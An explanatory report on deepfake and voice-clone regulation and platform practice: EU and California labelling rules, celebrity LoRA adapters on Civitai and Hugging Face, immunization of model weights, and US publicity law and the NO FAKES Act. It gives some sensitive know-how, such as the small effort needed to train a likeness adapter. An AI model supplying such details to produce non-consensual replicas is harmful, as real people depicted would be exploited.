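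The European Commission's voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that signatories must usually combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark, because no single method is considered reliable enough. They must also try to preserve marks in material that users feed into their systems. For audio-only content, Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes spoken disclaimers as an alternative to visible labels.

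About 190 organizations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Resemble AI and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the code's first draft suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in their weights during training.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and an amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. It now applies to providers of any generative system publicly accessible in the state, with a few exemptions. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.

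The hidden label is still required for images, video and audio where technically feasible. The text of SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires the label to give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the media. The label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers must also offer a free tool for checking the label, but may limit access to prevent misuse. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

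Systems designed primarily as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. This may spare people who speak through a synthetic version of their own voice from having their everyday speech marked as AI-generated.

More of California's duties come from an earlier amendment, AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* page for AB 853 (2025) shows.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU marking duty for new systems and disclosure duty for deepfakes; California's original Act |
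| 30 September 2026 | California's wider definition of a provider and revised labels |
| 2 December 2026 | EU marking duty for systems already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California's duties for large online platforms and sites that host models |
| 1 January 2028 | California's duties for makers of new cameras, phones and recorders |

From January 2027, large platforms must show users the available records of a file's origin and may not knowingly remove them. C2PA records are easy to delete, and this rule should reduce that problem, at least on those platforms.

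Neither law makes a label depend on the consent of the person depicted. Someone could publish a correctly labelled replica of a person who had refused, and the person depicted would need a different law to challenge it. Labels also do little for a singer whose fans enjoy an imitation they know is artificial.

California's rules are especially hard to apply to open-weight models. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer adds labels, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. But the provider has no duty to monitor licensees, and it may never learn who downloaded a public model. The January 2027 rules therefore also bar sites that distribute models from knowingly offering a generative system that fails to add the required labels.

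## Models fine-tuned on real people and the sites that share them

Sites that distribute generative models also decide whether to host models built to imitate a particular person. Once a developer openly releases a capable image model, users can train a LoRA adapter on photographs of one person and upload the resulting file. Anyone who downloads it can use it with their own copy of the base model to generate images of that person, without finding photographs or training anything.

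According to guides and model descriptions that Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found for *Deepfakes on Demand*, making an adapter takes only about 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

### How many models, and of whom

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models that users had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, by the end of 2024. The models had 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Four in five were LoRA adapters. The first appeared in November 2022, when the site launched. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its FLUX image model, and users added almost 2,400 models that December.

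Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Forty-six depicted film and television performers, 25 musicians, 14 performers in sexual content and 13 internet personalities. Further down the list, the tag "Celebrity" covered people who were hardly famous, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

A small share of users uploaded most of the models. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one each, and those models made up 4 percent of the total. One user had uploaded 975.

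Hawkins and colleagues searched for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a much larger site for AI models of all kinds. They excluded rarely downloaded models and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to decide which were meant to depict a real person.

| Site | Stable Diffusion models of real people | FLUX models of real people |
|---|---|---|
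| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |

The comparison exaggerates the difference between the sites, because the Civitai sample contained only LoRA adapters, while the Hugging Face sample also included other kinds of models. Across both sites, 96 percent of the models of real people depicted women. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people had consented.

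The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so the study doesn't show how good the likenesses were or what people did with them. The tags give some indication of how the models were used. Creators tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.1 percent "nsfw" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual or otherwise explicit). Civitai banned explicit pictures of real people at the time, which gave creators a reason to avoid the "nsfw" tag.

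A second count, using a different label, produced nearly the same figure. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined 221,304 adapters on Civitai in January 2025 and found that 33,804, or 15 percent, carried the site's flag for models of real people. They had three language models identify each subject from the file name and tags. Discarding cases where their answers differed left a list of 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were the second largest among women.

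This method can only identify people with a public record, so private individuals are missing from the list. Civitai let users post "bounties", rewards in its own currency for the best model of a requested subject. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports at least one bounty for a private person with no significant presence online.

Neither study counted voice models. The adapters that Saygili and colleagues trained on a few minutes of speech are also small files that people could share in the same way. But a ready-made adapter is less necessary for someone with a zero-shot cloning model, because a short recording of the person is enough, so a count of shared voice models would probably understate how many people's voices others have copied.

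### Civitai's ban

Until May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people as long as the pictures advertising them were not sexual or suggestive. People could ask the site to remove a model of themselves. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the rule on advertising pictures left a large gap, because a creator could post modest samples for a model that others would download to make explicit pictures.

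Payment companies forced Civitai to change. The site had already stopped creators from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, but it still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site had to stop taking card payments on 23 May, so users could no longer buy its currency or start memberships.

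Civitai announced the ban on 22 May in *Policy Update* (2025). The ban covers every model or image based on a real person, famous or private, even if the picture is innocent. Civitai described the change as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies and said it had to be complete that week. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai also attributed the ban partly to new AI regulations in the United States and Europe.

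Two months later, Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting sexual content and models of real celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art was also under pressure from payment companies.

Pressure from payment processors can work faster than a law, but it does not separate models made with consent from those made without it. Civitai's ban covers a model of an actor who wants fans to use her likeness as well as a model of someone who never agreed. The pressure also works only on sites that need card payments, so it would have little effect on people who share files for free.

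### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their banned models, and other users were already organizing to save them. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

That is about 15 percent of the roughly 34,000 models that the two studies had counted on Civitai some months earlier. The share that survived must be higher, because other users had moved their models to Tensor.Art before its restrictions, and nobody can count private copies. Still, most of the banned models did not reappear in this archive, so the ban probably made many of them harder to find. No study has measured whether people made fewer replicas as a result.

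Anyone could search the archive with a public tool, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Its reporter found a model for making sexual images of an actress, who looked like a teenager in the samples, that had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed, the company removed some of them but did not ban the few users who had uploaded much of the material, though banning them would have been an easy way to slow the copying.

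### Rules and enforcement at the main hosts

| Host | Rule on models of real people | Evidence on enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Banned since May 2025, with or without consent | Removed the models, but users had copied thousands |
| Tensor.Art | Models of real celebrities restricted since July 2025 | Kamachee and colleagues describe active moderation of sexual content |
| Hugging Face | Forbidden without the explicit consent of the person represented | Removed some reported models and left others up |

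Hugging Face's rule comes closest to a consent requirement. Since at least 2023, the company has forbidden content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. It separately bans sexual content made without consent. A rule like this is hard to enforce if uploaders don't have to show that anyone agreed. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites ask for evidence of consent before hosting a model of a person. This evidence would resemble the spoken statements that some voice-cloning services require, but the site would need to check each model only once, however many people downloaded it.

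Hugging Face also runs models through Spaces, free demonstration apps that work in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the research group AI Forensics, sampled up to 100 of the most popular Spaces in each of 14 categories and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent of these checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The audit also found that seven of nine leading image-editing models would undress a woman in a computer-generated photograph when prompted.

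Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors wanted. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message. In one week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Of these sexual requests, 83 percent were requests to undress or sexualize a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Only 3.6 percent of the requests involved recognizable public figures. Some of the uploaded pictures may have been computer-generated, so these percentages don't translate directly into numbers of victims.

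None of these visitors needed a model of a particular person, because a general editor takes the face from the uploaded photograph. A site that deletes every celebrity adapter but runs unfiltered editors therefore leaves private people exposed. But a Space runs on the host's servers, so the host could check requests as any other hosted service can. Two days after WIRED reported on the audit, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the leading Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked Hugging Face what review such tools had gone through before release.

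### Cloud hosts, search engines and app stores

Companies that supply computing power also have some control. When Civitai users generated pictures on the site, OctoML did the computing on Amazon's servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML's executives had said some of the results "could be categorized as child pornography", and both companies introduced new measures against abuse after the investigation. A cloud company can refuse such work, but it can't stop people who download a model and run it at home.

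Search engines can make models and the services built on them harder to find. The best evidence for this approach comes from copyright piracy, where sales of legal copies rose by 11 to 14 percent when search results no longer linked to pirated ones, according to research cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). App stores can act against finished products. Apple threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from its store over sexual deepfakes, according to a letter described in an NBC News report that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites.

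### Weights that resist fine-tuning

A developer could also try to release a model that people can't easily train on a chosen subject. Ordinary concept erasure does not achieve this, since fine-tuning can bring erased people back. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, proposed "immunizing" a model before release. Like Anti-DreamBooth, IMMA solves one problem nested in another, but it changes the model's weights where Anti-DreamBooth changes the photographs:

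choose θ to maximize L(θ, φ*, x₁)

where φ* minimizes L(θ, φ, x₂)

L is the fine-tuning loss, and x₁ and x₂ are different pictures of the subject. In the second line, a simulated imitator trains the weights φ, such as a LoRA adapter, on top of the released weights θ. In the first line, the developer looks for a θ that makes this training work badly. Repeating the whole training run before each adjustment to θ would take too long, so the software simulates only one step. It adjusts only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture.

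Zheng and Yeh tested this on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased one of ten kinds of object, such as a parachute or a church. They trained a LoRA adapter on 20 pictures of the erased object, then used a classifier to check whether the model could draw it again. After three passes through the pictures, the classifier recognized the object in 45.5 percent of images from the ordinary erased models and 2.2 percent of images from the immunized ones.

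The model became much worse at other uses. Recognition of the nine objects it was supposed to keep fell from 70.6 to 49.3 percent. The effect of immunization also varied with the training method. When Zheng and Yeh taught immunized models new objects from a few photographs, one measure of similarity to the real object fell by an average of 28 percent with a LoRA version of DreamBooth but only 12 percent with full DreamBooth. Their sample pictures show an immunized model failing to learn a person's face, but they give no measurements for faces.

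*GIFT*, by Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), tries to reduce the damage. Its software alternates between two kinds of training step. One is ordinary training on harmless pictures, which preserves the model's general ability. The other uses pictures of the forbidden subject and reduces

−‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖² + β Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − nⱼ‖²

The first term is the usual noise-prediction error with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes the model worse at the subject. In the second term, zⱼ is the activity in layer j of the network when it processes such a picture, and nⱼ is random noise with the same average and spread. This term scrambles what the inner layers have stored about the subject, which further training might otherwise recover. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

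In one test, ESD erased Van Gogh's style from a model, but the model relearned it within 100 steps of fine-tuning. GIFT prevented this until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce its training pictures but still could not apply the style to a new subject. With sexual content, GIFT still blocked relearning at 2,500 steps, the longest run that Abdalla and colleagues show. IMMA also blocked it, but impaired the model's ability to learn harmless subjects more than GIFT did.

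Abdalla and colleagues did not test GIFT on people, and there are reasons to expect it to work less well on them. They count it as a success when a model can only repeat its training pictures, because the model has not learned the style. But if those pictures were photographs of a woman, the output would still show her face. They also warn that GIFT can make a model worse at harmless subjects that look like the forbidden one, and human faces have a lot in common.

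The developer must also know in advance whom to protect. Both methods need pictures of the forbidden subject, and both studies focus on one subject at a time. Zheng and Yeh immunized a model against three objects in turn, but the damage to other subjects may grow with each addition. Protecting everyone who has refused to be replicated would mean collecting photographs of all of them and immunizing the model thousands of times, and it would still not protect people who had never heard of the model.

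### Staged release and withheld weights

A developer who is unsure how people will use a model can release it in stages. Kamachee and colleagues describe a developer first offering the model only as a hosted service, then letting customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, and later releasing some of its layers. At each stage the developer can watch for misuse and change the model. The researchers checked the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators, and none mentioned staged release or described testing the model after harmful fine-tuning.

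A trial period can reveal only misuse that is possible with existing tools, so it can miss a model's main risk. Stability AI ran a beta test of Stable Diffusion before releasing the weights in August 2022. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company did not report any testing for intimate images of real people during this period. Such tests could not have covered misuse through DreamBooth, which appeared only in September and let users add a private person to the model from a few photographs.

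OpenAI had been more cautious with DALL-E 2 that April. It kept the image generator on its own servers, blocked celebrities' names and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale. But they also report that users of Grok's image editor, a hosted service with weak controls, produced up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour at the peak of its misuse around the end of 2025, so hosting alone does not prevent misuse.

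The weights of some voice-cloning models, such as Meta's VoiceBox, have stayed private. Withholding weights hinders research. Outside researchers tested Teacher-Guided Unlearning on open models and found that it worked poorly on models other than VoiceBox, which would have been hard to discover if all cloning models were private.

People who have lost their speech have a different reason to want open models. If a hosted service closes, as Sora did, or raises its prices, a person who depends on it for a synthetic version of their old voice could lose that voice. An open model on their own computer keeps working and needs no internet connection. They also avoid a consent check they may be physically unable to complete. A developer could give researchers and clinics access under contract without a public release, but this would leave out people who have no clinic to apply for them.

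Withholding a speech model mainly affects whether imitators get a better tool, because they can already download Qwen3-TTS, which clones voices. Releasing a model without its cloning feature protects people even less, because others can add cloning by fine-tuning.

### Can anyone still control a released model?

The case against open release is that a developer can't take a model back, and the same is true of adapters. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai's ban could not affect models on users' own machines or in private channels. If one developer releases a capable model without safeguards, later developers may seem to gain nothing by being more careful.

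Kamachee and colleagues call this last step the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. Most people who make sexual deepfakes don't train models. They rely on a chain of a few developers, a few sharing sites, and apps that do the work for them, and every link can be made less convenient. Many offenders are teenagers, who may give up at a small obstacle. Early choices also shape what people build later, since users write tools and adapters for whichever model is popular.

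Their main evidence that developers' choices matter is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI trained on data filtered to remove sexual pictures. They found 37,075 models for sexual content on Civitai based on the 1.x versions and only 186 based on 2.x. Much of that gap exists because 2.x was unpopular for every purpose. For each model with ordinary content, there were 0.49 with sexual content for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, a fall of about 60 percent. Many users also stayed with the older version. Filtering made the new model less useful for abuse, but this comparison doesn't show that it led to less abuse overall.

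The comparison with piracy is also limited because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas there is no lawful substitute for an intimate picture of a classmate. Obstacles would have to make people give up, which the sales figures don't measure. Still, the 14.9 million downloads from Civitai suggest that a great many people prefer a ready-made model to training one, although training takes only 15 minutes, and these people are the easiest for a sharing site to stop.

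Policing the sharing sites most helps people famous enough that strangers have already built models of them. Someone who wants to imitate a colleague or former partner usually has photographs or recordings already and doesn't need an adapter from a sharing site. For the colleague or former partner, it matters more whether consumer apps and hosted services accept another person's face or voice without asking for consent.

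## The right to control a digital replica in United States law

When a website ignores a complaint, the person copied may have to sue. The United States has no general federal right to control one's voice or face, so the claim usually rests on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the use, usually commercial, of one's name, image or voice. The right differs from state to state, and many of the older laws deal mainly with advertising.

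### From a hired imitator to a cloned voice

The best-known case about an imitated voice involved a human singer rather than software. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song.

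In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court found that California's publicity statute did not cover the imitation of Midler's voice in a commercial, because the voice used was a backing singer's. But it held that Midler had a claim under California's judge-made law, which forbids sellers from deliberately imitating the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

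A cloned voice is legally similar to the backing singer's performance, since both are new recordings that imitate someone. The *Midler* rule could therefore apply to an advertisement that uses a singer's cloned voice. It would not have helped Eric Eiswert, the Maryland school principal, because he was not a famous singer and nobody used his voice to sell anything.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice, whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation. It covers unauthorized publication as well as advertising. People can also be liable under the Act for distributing software or a service whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without permission.

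An adapter fine-tuned on one singer's recordings fits that description well. A general speech model probably does not, since it can also read books aloud or clone the voice of a user who agrees. A website that sells only voice cloning and never checks consent is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether unauthorized cloning was its primary function or just something many customers did with it.

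### Consent or disclosure

California passed two laws on replicas in 2024. One covers contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent them. A vague term can therefore still bind an actor whose lawyer negotiated the contract.

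The other law covers deceased people whose voice or likeness has commercial value. Anyone who uses a digital replica of them in a film or sound recording needs the consent of whoever holds the rights, except for uses such as news and satire. The minimum damages are $10,000.

New York has a similar rule on contracts, and in December 2025 it passed two more laws. The first requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial use of a dead person's likeness. The second requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which it defines as computer-made performers who are not recognizable as any real performer. The disclosure law therefore does not cover a replica of a known actor, but the advertiser still needs consent under older law.

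| State law | What it requires | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Consent | Anyone |
| California's and New York's contract laws | A specific description of the uses, or a lawyer or union | People who license a replica to replace their own work |
| California's law on the dead | Consent from the rights holder | Dead people whose likeness has commercial value |
| New York's law on the dead | Consent from heirs or executors | Dead people, against commercial use |
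| New York's advertising law | Disclosure only | Viewers of advertisements |

California's AI Transparency Act also requires only disclosure.

### Two voice actors against Lovo

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on claims by two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. Lovo, one of the six voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports tested, had hired them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case, Oetken assumed the actors' account was true and considered only whether it would entitle them to a remedy.

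According to the complaint, a Lovo employee with an anonymous account paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the company would use them only for its research project, and the employee gave one. Sage received $400 to record scripts that a Lovo co-founder, also using a screen name, had described as test scripts for internal use.

The actors later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". When their lawyers complained, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned".

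| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived |
| New York's right of publicity | Survived |
| New York's consumer protection law | Survived |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived |
| Copyright in the cloned voices | Dismissed |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed |

The copyright claims show why a separate right in one's voice matters. Copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that Lovo's clones did not infringe because they imitated the actors' recordings without reproducing them. Sage's surviving claim concerns her real recording. According to the law firm Fredrikson, Oetken found she had adequately alleged that Lovo used it in promotional material beyond what she had licensed.

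Trademark law was also a poor fit for the case. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark and that its owner need not be a celebrity, quoting *Midler* that the human voice is "one of the most palpable ways identity is manifested". But a trademark identifies the source of a product, and here the voices were themselves the product Lovo sold.

The remaining claims relied on state law. New York's publicity statute forbids commercial use of a person's name, picture or voice without consent. Lovo argued that because a recent amendment covered digital replicas of the dead, the statute did not protect the living against them. Oetken rejected this argument. The contract claims were strong because Lehrman and Sage had asked in writing how Lovo would use the recordings, but most people whose voices are cloned by strangers have no contract on which to base such a claim.

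The case has not reached a trial. According to case records collected by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI litigation, the actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the claim that training on the recordings infringed copyright. Before the hearing, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company liquidates its assets. Oetken halted the case on 28 May 2026.

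Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. The actors hope to represent everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission, and Lovo had advertised that it built its software from "1000s of voices". If 1,000 people with valid claims split all of those assets, each would get about $245 before costs.

### The NO FAKES Act

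The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, would give every person a federal right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, are its lead sponsors. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, after replacing the text introduced in May with a revised version.

On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected on free-speech grounds, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

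The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The person need not be famous, and the use need not be commercial. Someone in Eiswert's position could sue over a fake recording that its maker had distributed publicly.

Two kinds of act would create liability:

- making an unauthorized replica available to the public;
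- making available a product or service that is primarily designed to produce unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercially significant use, or has a promoter who markets it for that purpose.

The bill's list does not include making a replica and keeping it private. On the most natural reading, it also leaves out playing a replica to a single victim over the telephone, because the bill refers to public distribution and communication. Blackburn presented the bill to the Senate as a tool against online scams. It would help against a fake advertisement on social media but might not cover a phone call that uses a cloned voice to ask someone's grandmother for money.

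Under the bill, defendants could not excuse an unauthorized replica by showing that they had disclosed the use of AI or said that the replica was unauthorized. This would close a gap in the labelling laws, which allow a correctly labelled replica of someone who refused consent.

Defendants are generally liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorized or wilfully avoided finding out. For online services that host user uploads, a formal notice or court order takes the place of this knowledge.

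The right would not cover several uses:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage in which the replica is relevant to the subject;
- documentaries and biographical works, unless they falsely suggest that the person really took part;
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- fleeting or negligible use.

These exclusions do not apply to replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct. The committee also added protection for purely coincidental resemblance, but only if the real person has not achieved public recognition or if their voice or likeness has no commercial value. Speech models have many built-in voices that belong to nobody, and some will inevitably resemble a real person's.

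The right would continue for ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, by showing that they still used the person's voice or likeness publicly. Under the committee's version, having a recording or film of the person on sale would meet this requirement.

### Limits on licences

People could license their replica but could not sell the right itself while alive, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A licence from a living adult would last at most ten years. It would have to be in writing, carry the person's own signature and describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. For someone under 18, a licence would last at most five years, need a court's approval and end when they turned 18.

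If the actors' account is accurate, Lovo's dealings with Lehrman and Sage would fail this test, because a promise to use recordings only for research does not describe selling the speaker's voice to subscribers.

The limits do not apply where a union agreement covers digital replicas. Films and recordings made under a valid licence can stay in use on the same terms after it expires, so an actor who declines to renew cannot withdraw them. The bill also does not prevent a company from asking to renew the licence for another ten years.

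### Notice, takedown and damages

Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it makes an exception for intellectual property law. The bill declares itself to be such a law, so websites could not rely on that protection. They could instead avoid liability by following a procedure:

1. The person copied, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the material. They must state that they believe in good faith that it is unauthorized and that none of the exclusions applies.
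2. The service removes the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. The bill sets no number of hours.
3. If the service mainly offers material that users upload, it must also remove later uploads of the same work that match its digital fingerprint.
4. The uploader may reply with a counter-notice, signed by hand in front of a notary. They must also accept the jurisdiction of a US court.
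5. The service may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person copied has sued.

The minimum damages depend on the defendant. People who can prove a larger loss would instead receive the amount of that loss plus the defendant's profits from the unauthorized use.

| Defendant | For an unauthorized replica | For a product that makes unauthorized replicas |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 |
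| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 |
| Any other company | $25,000 per work | $25,000 |

Courts could add punitive damages for wilful violations. Successful plaintiffs would also recover reasonable legal fees, without which few lawyers would take a $5,000 case.

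The bill would override state laws on replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, with exceptions for sexually explicit and election-related replicas. It would preserve any state rights to sue that existed on 2 January 2025, including rights to sue toolmakers. The ELVIS Act and California's two laws would therefore survive. New York's law on heirs' consent came later, so the bill could displace it where the two overlap.

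### The developer of a general speech model

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that can clone any voice from a short recording, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-TTS. A stranger downloads it and publishes a fake song in a well-known singer's voice.

The company would not be liable for the song. The bill has a safe harbour that protects people who distribute products capable of making replicas from liability for replicas that others publish, unless the product itself targets specifically identified people in one of the ways described above. A general model has many lawful uses and does not target specific people.

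The company could lose this protection if it advertised the model as a way to make a named singer perform new songs without her permission, because the model would then fall under the rule on products. It could also be liable if it posted an unauthorized clip of her on its website as a demonstration, because the safe harbour covers only the distribution of the tool.

The bill's safe harbour does not depend on precautions. A developer that builds in a watermark, refuses certain voices or withholds the cloning feature gets the same protection as one that does none of this. The safe harbour also covers hosted services, so a voice-cloning website that only asks customers to tick a box would not be liable for what they publish, as long as the service has substantial lawful uses and does not target particular people. The bill therefore gives providers little new reason to check consent.

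The bill does almost nothing at the point where cloning becomes possible. There is a case for limiting liability this way, because a developer cannot know what strangers will do with a model after downloading it. Liability for every misuse would probably end the open release of speech models, including for researchers and people who have lost their speech.

### A user who shares a model of one singer

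Now suppose another user fine-tunes the model on the singer's recordings and uploads the adapter under her name. The adapter is hard to defend as a general tool because its purpose is to reproduce one identified person. The uploader also presumably knows that the singer did not agree.

The uploader would owe at least $5,000 for the adapter, however many people downloaded it. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 "Celebrity" models. If someone uploaded that many after the bill became law, and each model depicted a different person who had not agreed, the minimum damages would be almost $4.9 million.

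The bill does not define "product", though it covers making one available to the public and does not require a sale. One of its tests is whether a product has other "commercially significant" uses, which is awkward to apply to a free file. The exclusions for satire and news refer to how someone uses a replica, so it is unclear whether they would protect a person who shares a model of a politician intended only for parody.

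People who download the adapter and make songs for themselves would owe nothing. Each of them would become liable only by publishing a replica.

### The site that hosts the model

Apart from the takedown procedure, the bill creates no duty to monitor, so the site would not have to look for unauthorized models. Once the singer sent a valid notice, the site would have to remove the adapter promptly. If it ignored her, it would owe at least $25,000, or $750,000 if it had made no good-faith effort to follow the rules.

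Sites whose primary function is distributing models of people without consent could not use the takedown procedure to avoid liability. Civitai could probably have used it even before banning models of real people, because such models were a small share of its adapters.

A platform that removes a model might not have to keep it off. The bill's duty to remove later copies covers works that embody a replica, such as a song or video. A model file is a tool for making such works, so the duty does not appear to cover it. If another user uploaded the same adapter the next day, the singer would have to send another notice. If the bill had been law when users copied Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, the people depicted would have had to find and report those copies.

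It is also unclear whether model-sharing sites count as upload services. The bill's definition of uploaded material lists videos, images, audio files and "other similar material", and a court might decide that model weights are not similar. A site outside this category could still register to use the takedown procedure. It would then have no duty to match fingerprints, but it would need a policy of closing the accounts of repeat violators in appropriate cases. That policy could do more than fingerprint matching against the few people who upload most of the models.

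### Why matching misses a new replica

A fingerprint identifies a particular piece of material. Suppose the singer reports a clip x, and the platform computes its fingerprint F(x). The platform must then remove a later upload y if

F(y) = F(x)

The simplest choice for F is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, as in C2PA records. The match therefore fails if the clip is converted to another format. The bill also lets platforms choose a tool that can still match the clip after compression.

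Even a tolerant fingerprinting tool will not find a new replica. The bill's definition requires it to be "effectively certain" that a fingerprint won't match a different piece of material, such as a song made by typing new lyrics into the same model. The user can therefore replace each deleted song with a new one, and the singer has to find it and send another notice, though each song could add $5,000 to what the user owes.

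To catch new replicas, platforms would have to compare voices or faces, which would lead to the same false and missed matches as in opt-out registries. Two different files almost never share a fingerprint. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two unrelated files match is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The bill's sponsors chose a duty that platforms can perform almost without error, but it doesn't cover new replicas.

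YouTube's likeness detection already compares faces for people who enrol. The bill would neither require nor discourage this. Voluntarily using a tool to remove content would not, by itself, count as knowledge of a violation.

### Speech, false notices and signed-away licences

Cruz asked whether the bill could apply to the AI-generated images that President Trump shares or to satire from sites like The Onion. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that two other Republican senators, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, also raised free-speech concerns in committee. Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech, and the sponsors' summary cites the bill's exclusions for uses that the First Amendment protects.

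The exclusions are broad, and a court would probably protect obvious satire, but a platform has to decide before a court does. It owes nothing under the bill if it removes a realistic parody, but it owes at least $25,000 if it leaves the clip up and a court later disagrees that it was parody. Even if the platform thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of losing, keeping the clip up has an expected cost of at least $2,500, plus lawyers' fees.

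The bill reduces this risk in one situation, by limiting a registered platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. This limit does not help with a realistic parody, which is a digital replica even if it is lawful.

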